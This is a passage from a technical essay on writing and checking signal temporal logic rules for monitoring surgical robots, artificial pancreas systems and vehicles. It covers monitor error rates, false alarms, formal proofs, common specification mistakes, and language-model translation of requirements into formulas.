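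The trial covered 15 minutes of an operation that lasted more than two hours. The surgeon received no warnings, because the team was only testing whether monitoring was feasible. Afterwards, an expert checked 30 frames for each of the four instruments, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Monitor reports "visible" | Monitor reports "not visible" |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument really visible | 58 | 3 |
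| Instrument really not visible | 11 | 48 |

The rule was often violated during the trial. Gogoladze and colleagues attribute some of these violations to instruments that the network failed to detect, but most were probably genuine, since 48 of the 51 reports of a missing instrument in the table were correct. The network more often made the opposite error, reporting an instrument that was not there and so hiding a violation. This happened in 11 of 59 cases, six of them with the suction tool. The team suspects that the network erred because its final training used images from a different operation, the removal of the oesophagus.

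The rule itself is a bigger problem. The forceps were actually visible in only 11 of the 30 frames, so all four instruments were visible together in at most 11. If the sample was typical, a perfect monitor would have sounded the alarm for at least nine of the 15 minutes. The formula doesn't distinguish an instrument that has slipped out of sight inside the patient, which is dangerous, from one lying on a tray.

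### Rewriting the rules with a clock

An STL version can limit the rule to instruments inside the patient and allow brief absences:

G (inserted → F_[0,2] (visible ∨ ¬inserted))

An instrument may now leave the picture for up to two seconds, and a single misread frame no longer causes an alarm. But the longer window makes missed alarms much more likely. At 25 frames a second, the window contains 51 frames, and one false report of "visible" in any of them satisfies the formula. The network recognised a missing instrument in 48 of 59 cases. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would get 51 frames in a row right only about once in 37,000 attempts, and the alarm would almost never sound. Real errors probably persist for several frames, so this figure is too pessimistic, but an "eventually" operator is clearly a poor match for a detector that sometimes reports missing instruments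 as visible.

Counting frames works better. With the total-time operator of *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, the rule could require an inserted instrument to be visible for at least one second in total during any two seconds, or 25 of 50 frames. At the error rates from the trial, the network would detect the instrument in about 9 of those 50 frames when it is not visible and in about 48 when it is, so the 25-frame threshold separates the two cases well.

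The clock matters most for hesitant movement. The 2024 formula forbids a tool speed that is above a limit s in one state, below it in the next and above it again in the one after that. With "fast" for a speed above s, it amounts to

G ¬(fast ∧ X ¬fast ∧ X X fast)

At 100 readings a second, this detects only dips that last a single reading, or about a hundredth of a second. Such a dip is more likely to be sensor noise than hesitation. A surgeon who really hesitates for half a second produces about 50 slow readings in a row, and the formula permits that. In STL, a dip can have a duration:

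dip = ↓fast ∧ G_[0,0.2] ¬fast ∧ F_[0.2,1] fast

The tool slows down, stays slow for at least 0.2 seconds and is fast again within a second. One dip is unremarkable, so a warning might wait for three in quick succession:

G ¬(dip ∧ F_(0,3] (dip ∧ F_(0,3] dip))

The numbers are only examples, and measuring time does not determine what they should be. A surgeon who grips, waits and pulls three times also violates this formula. The Utrecht team points out that a pace that looks aggressive for one surgeon may be normal for another who is very experienced. The team plans to learn each surgeon's usual movements from recordings and to warn when the surgeon departs from them.

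The third rule concerns heat. Without a clock, it forbids any use of an energy source within a distance d of a vital structure:

G ¬(energy on ∧ distance < d)

Surgeons sometimes have to work that close, and heat takes time to cause harm. The STL formula G F_[0,0.5] ¬(energy on ∧ distance < d) allows the source to stay on near the structure for up to half a second. A surgeon could still satisfy it by releasing the pedal for an instant every 0.4 seconds while the tissue keeps getting hotter. A limit on the total time, such as one second in any five, would prevent this. A monitor cannot check any version of the rule on a da Vinci robot until it can detect when the source is on.

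Other rules gain nothing from a clock. A speed limit for the tool tip, which *Monitoring robot assisted surgery using kinematics* (2024) writes in LTL, only compares the present speed with a threshold. The rule against leaving gauze in the wound is about order. The Utrecht team's formula for it, G ¬(gauze U (suturing ∧ gauze)), is equivalent to the simpler G ¬(suturing ∧ gauze), because an "until" is already true if its right side is true now. It fails if tissue hides the gauze from the camera. A formula with "since" avoids this by relying on what went in and came out:

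G (closing → ¬(¬gauze removed S gauze inserted))

With more than one piece of gauze, the monitor also has to count them.

### A boundary that the tool cannot cross

Some surgical robots can stop the tool themselves instead of only warning the surgeon. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) analysed a simplified version of the controller of an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's push into a speed. The tool must not cross a flat boundary defined before the operation.

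Far from the boundary, the tool moves freely. Within a distance D of it, the robot reduces the speed towards the boundary in proportion to the remaining distance p. If the surgeon's push would otherwise move the tool at speed v, the distance changes at the rate

p′ = −v·p/D

and therefore shrinks as p₀·e^(−vt/D), where p₀ is the distance at the start. With a slow zone of 10 mm and a push worth 20 mm per second, a tool that enters the zone is 1.4 mm from the boundary after one second and 0.2 mm after two. It gets ever closer but never arrives.

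The theorem has the form p ≥ 0 → [ctrl] p ≥ 0. If the tool starts on the permitted side, it stays there throughout every run of the control program. In STL, every run satisfies G (p ≥ 0). The model represents the surgeon's input as an arbitrary force assigned at the start of each step, so the proof holds whatever force the surgeon applies. The team supplied a loop invariant, a condition that stays true through every cycle of the controller, and the proof program KeYmaera completed the rest automatically.

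This first model assumes the controller responds continuously. If it sets the speed only once every ε seconds, the tool travels v·ε·p/D before the next response, and it stays on the safe side only if v·ε is at most D. In the example, responding every half second is just fast enough. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore add a limit on the time between responses to the model. They also add a second dimension, a boundary at any angle, and a force that can grow or shrink within a step. The improved controller needs a separate case for each way the tool's curved path might meet the boundary. They prove that this controller keeps the tool behind a single boundary for all possible inputs.

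This proof holds whatever the surgeon does, because the robot can always refuse to move towards the boundary. The same approach can't show that a stitch will be good, because some sequences of forces produce a bad stitch and the robot can't make the surgeon choose others. Any proof about the quality of the surgeon's work would need a model of how surgeons behave, which varies from one surgeon to another and changes as they tire.

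Robots that carry out a task by themselves avoid this difficulty. *Robotic Surgery* (Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues, 2011) discusses formal methods for verifying the control systems of such robots. Related work used Ariadne, a tool for reachability analysis, to study needle punctures and laser incisions. A proof about a puncture has to cover every combination of speed and delay. Suppose a needle advances at 4 to 6 mm per second, the robot notices within 0.1 seconds that the tissue has given way, and the needle takes up to 0.05 seconds more to stop. The tip then travels at most 0.9 mm beyond the surface. This limit would not hold, however, if the tissue first bent inwards by 3 mm and then sprang back over the needle.

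Tissue is therefore also hard to model. The base of the skull is a favourable case because bone keeps its shape. In oesophagus surgery, as Gogoladze and colleagues point out, soft tissue moves with every breath and heartbeat and changes as the surgeon cuts through it. A boundary drawn around the aorta before the operation would soon be in the wrong place. A proof based on that boundary would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the aorta is protected.

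### Limits learned from demonstrations

If nobody can write down how a surgeon should move, a program can try to learn it from examples. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) based *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* on the observation that a movement can be right in one step of a task and wrong in the next. For example, opening the gripper is correct when the robot is over the tray but a mistake while it is still carrying something.

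Five people without any experience of the console moved blocks with a Raven II, an open research robot. The blocks stood for dead tissue that a surgeon has to remove. From ten successful runs, the monitor learned the highest and lowest gripper angle and tool position for each step. The resulting rules have a form that STL could express directly:

G (carrying → a_min ≤ gripper angle ≤ a_max)

The team then replayed successful runs with faults deliberately added and counted how often a violation of the limits preceded a real failure. They tested the learned limits and a looser set, one standard deviation wider.

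| Fault | Limits | Failures predicted | False alarms in harmless runs | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of the tool | as learned | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump of the tool | wider | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Dropped block | as learned | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 14.4 s |
| Dropped block | wider | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 11.4 s |

Either setting works reasonably well for dropped blocks, but neither is usable for sudden jumps, because the strict limits raise an alarm in most harmless runs and the wider ones miss every failure. A setting in between might do better. The robustness of the same 20 runs would have shown the trade-off for every width without further experiments.

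A time window might also help. Yasar and colleagues found that failures usually follow a prolonged violation of the limits. A formula that tolerates violations of up to half a second would remove the alarms caused by shorter ones, but would also reduce the warning time for jumps from 1.7 seconds to about 1.2.

Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, replaced the fixed limits with neural networks. One network recognises the current gesture, such as pushing the needle through the tissue, and a second, trained only on that gesture, detects whether the surgeon is making an error. They tested this on a simulated Raven II that moved blocks and on 39 recordings of surgeons sewing on a practice model. In those recordings, 144 of 793 gestures contained an error, such as a second attempt at positioning the needle.

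The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors the monitor detects. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Task | Monitor | F1 score | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing | one network for all gestures | 0.72 | 221 ms before the error |
| Sewing | a network for each gesture | 0.76 | 57 ms after the error |
| Moving blocks | one network for all gestures | 0.73 | 457 ms after the error |
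| Moving blocks | a network for each gesture | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after the error |

Knowing the gesture makes the alarms more accurate but also later, because the monitor has to recognise the gesture first. The figures of 57 and 1,693 milliseconds, which the paper's summary calls "reaction time" windows, are average delays rather than advance warning. The delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of about one second for sewing and more than five for moving blocks. In the sewing task, the gesture-specific monitor raised the alarm before 44% of the errors.

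A timed formula would be a better way to state what the monitor has to achieve:

G (↑error → (O_[0,1] alarm ∨ F_[0,0.5] alarm))

An alarm must occur within the second before each error or the half second after it. The share of errors that meet this condition would be more informative to a surgeon than an average.

### How many alarms a surgeon can bear

Gogoladze and colleagues warn that too many false alarms distract surgeons and may lead them to ignore real ones. They do not say how many would be acceptable. They plan to show the monitor's output to surgeons who are watching an operation but not performing it, and ask them how useful each warning is.

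This requirement is demanding because the monitor makes so many checks. A two-hour operation has 180,000 video frames. A monitor that is wrong in one frame out of a thousand, with errors in separate frames, would interrupt the surgeon 180 times, or once every 40 seconds on average. In the stomach operation, the network missed a visible instrument in 3 of 61 cases, about 50 times that error rate. Some smoothing over time is therefore unavoidable, but for collision rules it leaves the surgeon less time to react.

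Distance rules have the same problem in another form. An alarm at the moment when the tool touches the aorta is correct and useless, while an alarm at 1 cm would often sound during normal work near the aorta. The Utrecht team suggests taking the phase of the operation and the tool's speed and direction into account. One way is to require

G (distance > 0.5·c + 1)

where the distance is in millimetres and c is the speed towards the aorta in millimetres per second, or zero if the tool is moving away. A tool that approaches at 10 mm per second then triggers the alarm at 6 mm, half a second before it would be 1 mm away. A tool that is holding still can stay 2 mm from the aorta without any alarm.

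The Virginia group has since turned to errors in the connection between surgeon and robot. Alemzadeh's *Activity-Aware Error Recovery in Tele-Operated Surgical Robots* reports tests with half-second delays and with half of all data packets lost, and describes recovery methods that depend on what the surgeon is doing. Alemzadeh also concludes that monitors combining expert rules with learned values perform better than monitors built from either alone. The group's study of insulin delivery, which uses STL, supports this conclusion.

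### Insulin delivery

An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor, a control program and an insulin pump that together regulate the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can quickly cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, and too little damages tissue over the long term.

An artificial pancreas is easier to describe in STL than a surgical robot, for several reasons. Its main signals, glucose and insulin, are numbers that it already records. Medical guidelines state limits in figures, such as a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Its controller acts every five minutes, whereas a surgical robot's control cycle lasts a millisecond. Good simulated patients are also available, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts one simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, for preclinical tests.

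Timed requirements come up naturally. One guideline-based rule is that if glucose falls below a patient's usual range, the system must bring it back within, say, 25 minutes:

G (glucose < λ → F_[0,25] glucose > λ)

where λ is the level that the patient's glucose exceeds 90% of the time. Other requirements concern total time, such as "glucose is below 70 for no more than one hour a day". *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* accordingly uses an artificial pancreas as a case study.

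Cameron and colleagues applied falsification to artificial-pancreas controllers in 2015. Such a search can vary the size and time of meals, the starting glucose level and the sensor errors until the simulated patient leaves the permitted range. (The pacemaker benchmark above is a similar search with a single input.) The robustness of G (70 < glucose < 180) is a poor guide for this search because it is the same at glucose levels of 50 and 200, which are both 20 units outside the range, even though 50 is much more dangerous.

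Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, use an established risk function that corrects for this:

risk = 10·(1.509·((ln glucose)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both ends of the permitted range. It is 22.5 at 50 mg/dL but only 11.6 at 200 mg/dL. Zhou and colleagues use the function to decide which simulated runs count as hazardous, but a falsification tool could also use it as a signal, with the requirement G (risk < 7.7).

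### Thresholds for each patient

Zhou and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command on its way from the controller to the pump. It has 12 STL rules, each of which describes a situation and the command that would be dangerous in it. Besides the glucose level, the rules use the insulin on board, which is the amount from earlier doses that is still active. One of them is

G ((glucose > target ∧ insulin on board < β) → ¬stop insulin)

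If glucose is too high and little insulin is active, the pump must not stop.

Experts can write the form of such a rule, but the right value of β differs from patient to patient. To find it, the team put faults into the controller's software, ran the simulation and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. For each hazardous run, r is the margin by which the run falls inside the danger zone that the rule describes. The program chooses the threshold with the lowest average loss, where

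loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The loss is 5.4 if a run lies outside the zone by 2, but 1.2 if it lies inside by 2. Missing a hazard therefore adds much more to the loss than drawing the zone too wide, although a zone that is far too wide also increases the loss. Suppose the insulin on board was 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 units when the pump wrongly stopped in three hazardous runs. If the zone has to include all three, the best threshold is 2.0 units, the smallest that does so.

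None of the 12 rules contains a deadline. Each is an "always" over the whole run, and time comes in only through the rates at which glucose and insulin change. A separate formula does have one. It requires a correcting action within a time t_s after a dangerous situation arises:

G ((F_[0,t_s] correction) S danger)

Under the usual definition of "since", this formula is false for a patient who is never in danger, because "since" requires its right side to have been true at some point. The bounded-response pattern, G (danger → F_[0,t_s] correction), would express the intended requirement. The error had no consequences, because the team did not determine t_s and tested a fixed correction instead. So even in this study, the team did not test what distinguishes STL from a list of thresholds.

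### What the monitor achieved in simulation

The team tested the monitor with two controllers, each with its own simulator and ten virtual patients. Each run covered about 12 hours, roughly from dinner to the next morning, without meals or exercise. With 882 faults per patient, each controller had 8,820 runs.

In the runs with OpenAPS, an open-source controller, 34% of the faults led to a hazard, on average about three hours later. The share ranged from 7% for one patient to 92% for another, which supports setting thresholds for each patient. The table shows F1 scores for predicting hazards.

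| Monitor | OpenAPS | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Prediction with a model of the patient | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| The 12 rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Best neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The 12 rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The "up to 1.4 times increase" in F1 score in the paper's summary refers to the rise from 0.41 to 0.98, an increase of about 140%, which makes the new score 2.4 times the old one. But 0.41 is the score of the weakest competitor, which raised an alarm at 99% of harmless moments. The improvement over the patient model on the same simulator is under 3%. The results with OpenAPS are more convincing because the new monitor beats every alternative there by a clear margin.

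The warnings came about two hours before the hazard on average, while those for the sewing errors came 57 milliseconds too late. When the monitor also corrected the dangerous commands, it prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms. A decision tree, which warned even earlier, prevented 40% and caused 227 new ones. Some of the 46% that remained with the first monitor may be impossible for any monitor of this kind to prevent, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already in the body.

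For the three patients whose results the paper lists, thresholds learned from other patients missed 21% to 28% of the hazardous moments, while the patient's own thresholds missed at most 2%. Learning a patient's own thresholds takes several days of data and works best when the data include hazardous runs, but nobody can endanger a real patient to record those. When the team used only fault-free data, the monitor gave no warning in 9% of the hazardous runs. The hazardous runs would have to come from a simulation fitted to the patient, and the quality of the thresholds would depend on how accurate that simulation is.

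The tests leave out meals, exercise and glucose sensor errors, which are everyday events for real patients. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor data are correct or protected by other methods. They also tested the monitor on the same kinds of faults it had learned from.

False alarms could still be a burden. With OpenAPS, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 12% of the runs without a hazard, or roughly one night in eight. Every test run contained a fault, but faults should be rare in real use. If a dangerous fault occurred once in 1,000 nights and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the patient would get about 120 false alarms for every real one. Each false alarm would also change the patient's treatment, because the monitor responds to an alarm by stopping the insulin or delivering the maximum dose.

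## Whether the formula says what was meant

Monitors, searches and proofs don't check whether the formula states the requirement correctly, so a mistake in the formula carries over to the verdict. For each formula below, some trace satisfies the formula but violates the requirement, even though the formula looks like a fair translation.

| Requirement | Faulty formula | Trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
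| At some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds | F_[0,30] (speed > 100 → G_[0,20] speed > 100) | the car stays parked |
| After an alarm, the surgical tool comes to rest within 2 seconds and stays at rest for 3 | G (↑alarm → G_[0,2] F_[0,3] still) | the alarm sounds at 0 s; the tool is still at 2 s but moves at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 s |
| If the gap falls below 10 metres in the first minute, the car brakes within half a second | F_[0,60] (gap < 10) → F_[0,0.5] braking | the driver taps the brake at 0.2 s; the gap closes at 40 s and the car does not brake |

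The speed formula uses "if" where it needs "and". An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a parked car satisfies the formula. In fact, no trace can violate it. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) reports the formula as an answer from an online survey of people with a working knowledge of temporal logic.

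The tool formula has "always" and "eventually" in the wrong order. It requires that, for every moment in the first two seconds after the alarm, the tool be still at some point in the following three seconds. The moment 2 seconds after the alarm lies in all of these three-second windows, so a tool that is still only at that instant satisfies the formula. The correct order is F_[0,2] G_[0,3] still.

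The half second in the braking formula runs from the start of the drive, not from the moment the gap closes, because the second "eventually" is outside the first. If the deadline is inside an "always", as in G_[0,60] (gap < 10 → F_[0,0.5] braking), a new half second starts whenever the gap is too short.

### Can people spot the mistake?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge whether an STL specification ensures a goal. The 62 participants came mostly from the general public, with some from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 situations in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. A specification restricted the blue team's moves and was valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it and still lost.

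Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Most of the errors were dangerous ones, because participants usually judged a specification valid even when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

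Depending on the question, participants saw a formula, an indented English text or a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped slightly, but the 13 participants who knew the subject best were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as interpretable by humans, none of which had tested this on people.

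A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried a form of training. Each of the 55 participants judged ten situations with two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Two groups had to draw three plans that satisfied the specification and won before they could call it valid, or one plan that satisfied it and lost before they could call it invalid.

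| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a program checking each plan against the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The exercise may have reinforced the habit it was meant to correct, because three winning plans do not show that every plan wins. When a specification was invalid, participants who misjudged it were more likely than the others to have drawn plans that did satisfy it. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

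Both studies used a game that nobody had played before, and many of the participants were new to logic. An engineer who has worked on brakes for years would probably do better with a braking rule, but neither study shows how much better.

### Contradiction, redundancy and vacuity

A program can find some mistakes without knowing anything about the car or robot. Dokhanchi and colleagues check a formula in three steps:

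1. Validity: look for a trace that satisfies the formula and a trace that violates it. If nothing satisfies it, no system can comply. If nothing violates it, every system complies.
2. Redundancy: take one of several requirements joined by "and", and look for a trace that violates it but satisfies the others. If there is none, this requirement adds nothing.
3. Vacuity: rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, and replace one predicate with "false". If the original formula still implies the new one, that predicate had no effect.

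The program must account for how the predicates are related. In F_[0,10] (speed > 100 ∨ F_[0,10] speed > 80), the first predicate has no effect, but only because a speed above 100 is also above 80. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split overlapping predicates into separate ranges before the check.

The checks were tried on 87 formulas from a study of ViSpec, a graphical tool for writing requirements. The study's users were 20 people from Arizona State University with little experience of requirements and 10 people from industry who had worked with requirements. Five formulas failed the validity check, nine were redundant and five were vacuous. Most checks took seconds or minutes, but one formula took 11 hours to check.

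A redundancy can be a sign of a more serious error. One task required that at every moment in the first 40 seconds, the speed go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A participant wrote

G_[0,40] (speed > 100) ∧ G_[0,40] F_[0,10] (speed > 100)

The program correctly reported the right half of the formula as redundant. But the right half is the correct translation, and the left half wrongly requires the car to drive faster than 100 the whole time. Deleting the redundant half would therefore leave the mistake in place.

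The other 68 formulas passed all three checks but could still be wrong. The checks catch only the speed formula among those at the start of this section. The tool and braking formulas pass because each can be satisfied and violated, and every predicate in them matters.

Checks for contradictions between requirements can also miss a conflict. Suppose one rule keeps a surgical tool still for five seconds after an alarm, and another makes the tool retract within 0.2 seconds if the force is too high. If the force becomes too high one second after an alarm, the robot cannot obey both. Yet a program that looks for a trace satisfying both rules will find one easily, such as an operation without any alarms. To expose the conflict, an engineer has to add the awkward situation as a further condition:

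F (↑alarm ∧ F_[1,4] force > f_max)

Now no trace satisfies all three formulas, provided that the program is given the constraint that a retracting tool is not still. With dozens of rules, it also matters which ones conflict. Dokhanchi and colleagues first translate STL into MITL. According to *STLSat* (2026), this translation adds time and does not directly reveal a minimal set of conflicting requirements. *STLSat* and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) present methods that work on STL itself.

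A run can satisfy even a correct formula without testing the requirement, as with the cars that complied with the stop-sign rule because they never passed a stop sign. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore check each test run as well. For every implication, their program calculates the period in which the left side can affect the verdict, and reports the run if the left side was false throughout. For G_[0,60] (gap < 10 → F_[0,0.5] braking), this period is the first minute, so a gap that first falls below 10 after 70 seconds does not count as a test. In nested formulas the times add up. In G_[1,2] (p → G_[4,6] (q → F_[0,2] r)), q can affect the verdict only between 5 and 8 seconds. A thousand simulated drives without a violation are weak evidence that the car brakes in time if the gap fell below 10 in only three of them.

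### Drawing a formula and looking at examples

ViSpec users draw a requirement instead of typing a formula. They choose a pattern such as "always" or "eventually always", fill in the times and the threshold, and connect the resulting blocks on a timeline, and the software produces the formula. After a 90-second tutorial, a university group made formulas that experts in logic graded 4.4 out of 5 on average, and an industry group's formulas averaged 4.8. A grade of 4 meant that the formula was wrong but a debugging program could help repair it. The study had no comparison group that typed its formulas, so we can't tell from the grades whether drawing prevents mistakes.

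A graphical tool such as ViSpec rules out missing brackets and misspelt operators, but it does not prevent all mistakes, because the user still has to choose between "if" and "and". One ViSpec user produced a speed formula that no trace can violate.

Another approach is to show people what their formula permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes writing formulas with the help of STL Debugger, a program that generates a signal satisfying a given formula. The researchers had backgrounds in logic and still found the program useful for refining their first attempts.

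Some generated examples reveal an error better than others. For the faulty tool formula, a trace in which the tool rests for five seconds looks fine, but one in which it rests for only an instant reveals the error. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people a variety of traces that satisfy the formula with as little robustness as possible, which would automate the search for cases like the suicidal robot that one participant imagined.

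### Learning formulas from recordings

If people find it hard to write formulas, a program can try to derive them from examples. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) defines this task for LTL as finding a formula that is true on all the given good traces and false on all the given bad ones. The user can also impose conditions on the formula, for example that it be as short as possible. A more modest approach is to keep a formula written by experts and learn only its thresholds, as in the insulin monitor with limits for each patient.

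A formula learned from examples can only be as good as those examples. Suppose a program learns the threshold c in G (gap ≥ c) from five motorway drivers whose smallest gaps were 31, 28, 24, 19 and 6 metres. If all five count as good drivers, c can be at most 6 metres, and a monitor with this threshold would accept tailgating. This is a realistic danger, since more than a third of the vehicles recorded on German motorways broke the rule on safe distances. If somebody labels the last driver as bad, any threshold above 6 and up to 19 metres fits the data equally well, and the recordings do not determine which of these thresholds is safe.

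Learned formulas can also be hard to check. Siu and colleagues quote a formula from another paper; it begins with G_[470,491] (z < 1.69). A reader can see that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, but not what would be dangerous about 1.7, or why the rule should end at 491. If every recording had started a minute later, the program would have learned different numbers.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels traces as good or bad and answers questions in ordinary language, and the program derives a formula in LTL for finite traces. Such questions can settle what recordings leave open. For example, if asked whether the tool may rest for one instant and then move on, a surgeon would say no, which would rule out the faulty tool formula. But the surgeon can only judge the traces that the program presents.

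### Translation by language models

Language models can now turn an English sentence into a formula in seconds. Most of these formulas are well formed, but they may not mean what the sentence meant. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL and got 49 right. The paper calls well-formed but wrong translations "silent failures" because they produce no error message. *LTLGuard* (2026) used grammar rules and relevant examples to improve the output of Mistral-7B, a small model. This raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7% to about 40%.

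A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong signals, a problem that English, Walker and colleagues (2025) address in *GinSign*. If "speed" in a braking rule refers to wheel speed, a skidding car with locked wheels will count as stationary.

Accuracy figures depend heavily on what counts as correct. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, first compared each STL formula with a reference formula, part by part. They then had people judge 100 randomly chosen translations by meaning, accepting formulas that were equivalent to the reference or used different names for the same signals. These are the results for English:

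| Translator | Matches the reference | Right meaning, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL, a small model trained for the task | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 26% | 53% |

ReasonSTL is about twice as good as Claude-Opus-4.7 by the automatic comparison, but human judges found them equal, with both wrong almost half the time. ReasonSTL, the specially trained model, had mainly learned to write formulas in the expected form.

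Even the human judgement does not measure whether a formula captures what somebody wanted. For most of this test set, a template supplied the formula and a language model then described it in words, so there was no engineer's intention to compare the formula with. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct translation as one equivalent to the formula the user intended, but its data sets also use a reference formula in place of the user's intention. The paper's translator into LTL is small enough to run on a robot's own computer and always produces a well-formed formula, but it is designed to work without asking the user anything, so it cannot detect that an instruction was badly worded.

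Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, do ask. Their program looks for missing numbers and ambiguous phrases and questions the user before translating. In their own worked example, a signal x₂ has to "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds once another signal, x₁, exceeds 0.2. The program asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user replies that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is nevertheless

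F_[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G_[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

The formula counts the 30 seconds from time 0, the same mistake as in the braking formula above. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after a minute, the formula doesn't restrict x₂ from then on. It also turns a decrease of 0.5 into a value below 0.5. Counting time from the wrong point was also ChatGPT's main failure in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). The researchers asked it for all possible readings of five ambiguous sentences, and 11 of its 14 formulas matched a reading they had identified.

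Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, distinguish between what a person intends, what the person writes and what the formula means. After each translation into a formula, their program translates the formula back into English, and the user accepts it or explains what is wrong. In one example, a projector room's blackout blind has to stay closed for five minutes. The model first produced F_[0,300] closed, which the program translated back as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the next attempt was G_[0,300] closed.

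On 500 requirements written by experts, this procedure raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98% and 99.2%. A very weak model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. The English versions matched expert judgements of the formulas in 99.5% of cases.

This success is compatible with the finding that English text did not help people judge specifications, because the tasks differ. Users of the feedback program compare a sentence with what they want, while participants in the capture-the-flag game had to foresee every plan that a specification allowed. Reading a formula back in English would probably expose the error in the ClarifySTL example, but it would not reveal that a half-second braking deadline, correctly translated, is too long to prevent a collision.

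### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Even if every formula means exactly what its author intended and a car satisfies them all, the car may still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers. The self-driving car that got stuck in the middle of a junction, moving forward in jerks, could have satisfied every rule about collisions, distances and speed limits while it blocked the traffic. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". If Leveson is right, checking a system against its written requirements misses the cause of most of these accidents.

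One reply is that hazard analysis and field data can supply what is missing. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through a system's commands and ask of each what happens if it is missing, late, unnecessary or ends too soon. For braking, the rule G (gap < 10 → F_[0,0.5] braking) covers a missing or late command. The question about ending too soon reveals a real omission. While the gap is too short, a car that only taps the brake briefly every half second still satisfies this rule. A further formula closes the hole by allowing the car to release the brake only when the gap is long enough:

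G (↓braking → gap ≥ 10)

The reply works for hazards that arise from a command on the list, but less well when the problem lies in something the engineers did not think to list. A rule that a detector must not keep changing its classification of a pedestrian seems obvious now, but was much less obvious before the accident in Tempe.

Field data can reveal hazards that no formula covers, but often only after somebody has been harmed, and rare ones may not appear at all. If a hazard arises once in a million drives, there is only about a 10% chance that it will occur in 100,000 drives. Monitors do not help much, because they only report violations of existing formulas. People can find an unlisted hazard only by examining collisions, complaints and moments when a driver or surgeon had to intervene.

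Engineers can use these cases to test a set of requirements. They run all the formulas on a recording that ended badly, and if every formula is true, a requirement is missing. They don't need a theory of what went wrong, but they do need the relevant signals. If a da Vinci robot injures a patient by pressing too hard, a hospital that has only the video can tell that its formulas missed the injury, but it cannot write or test the missing rule about force.
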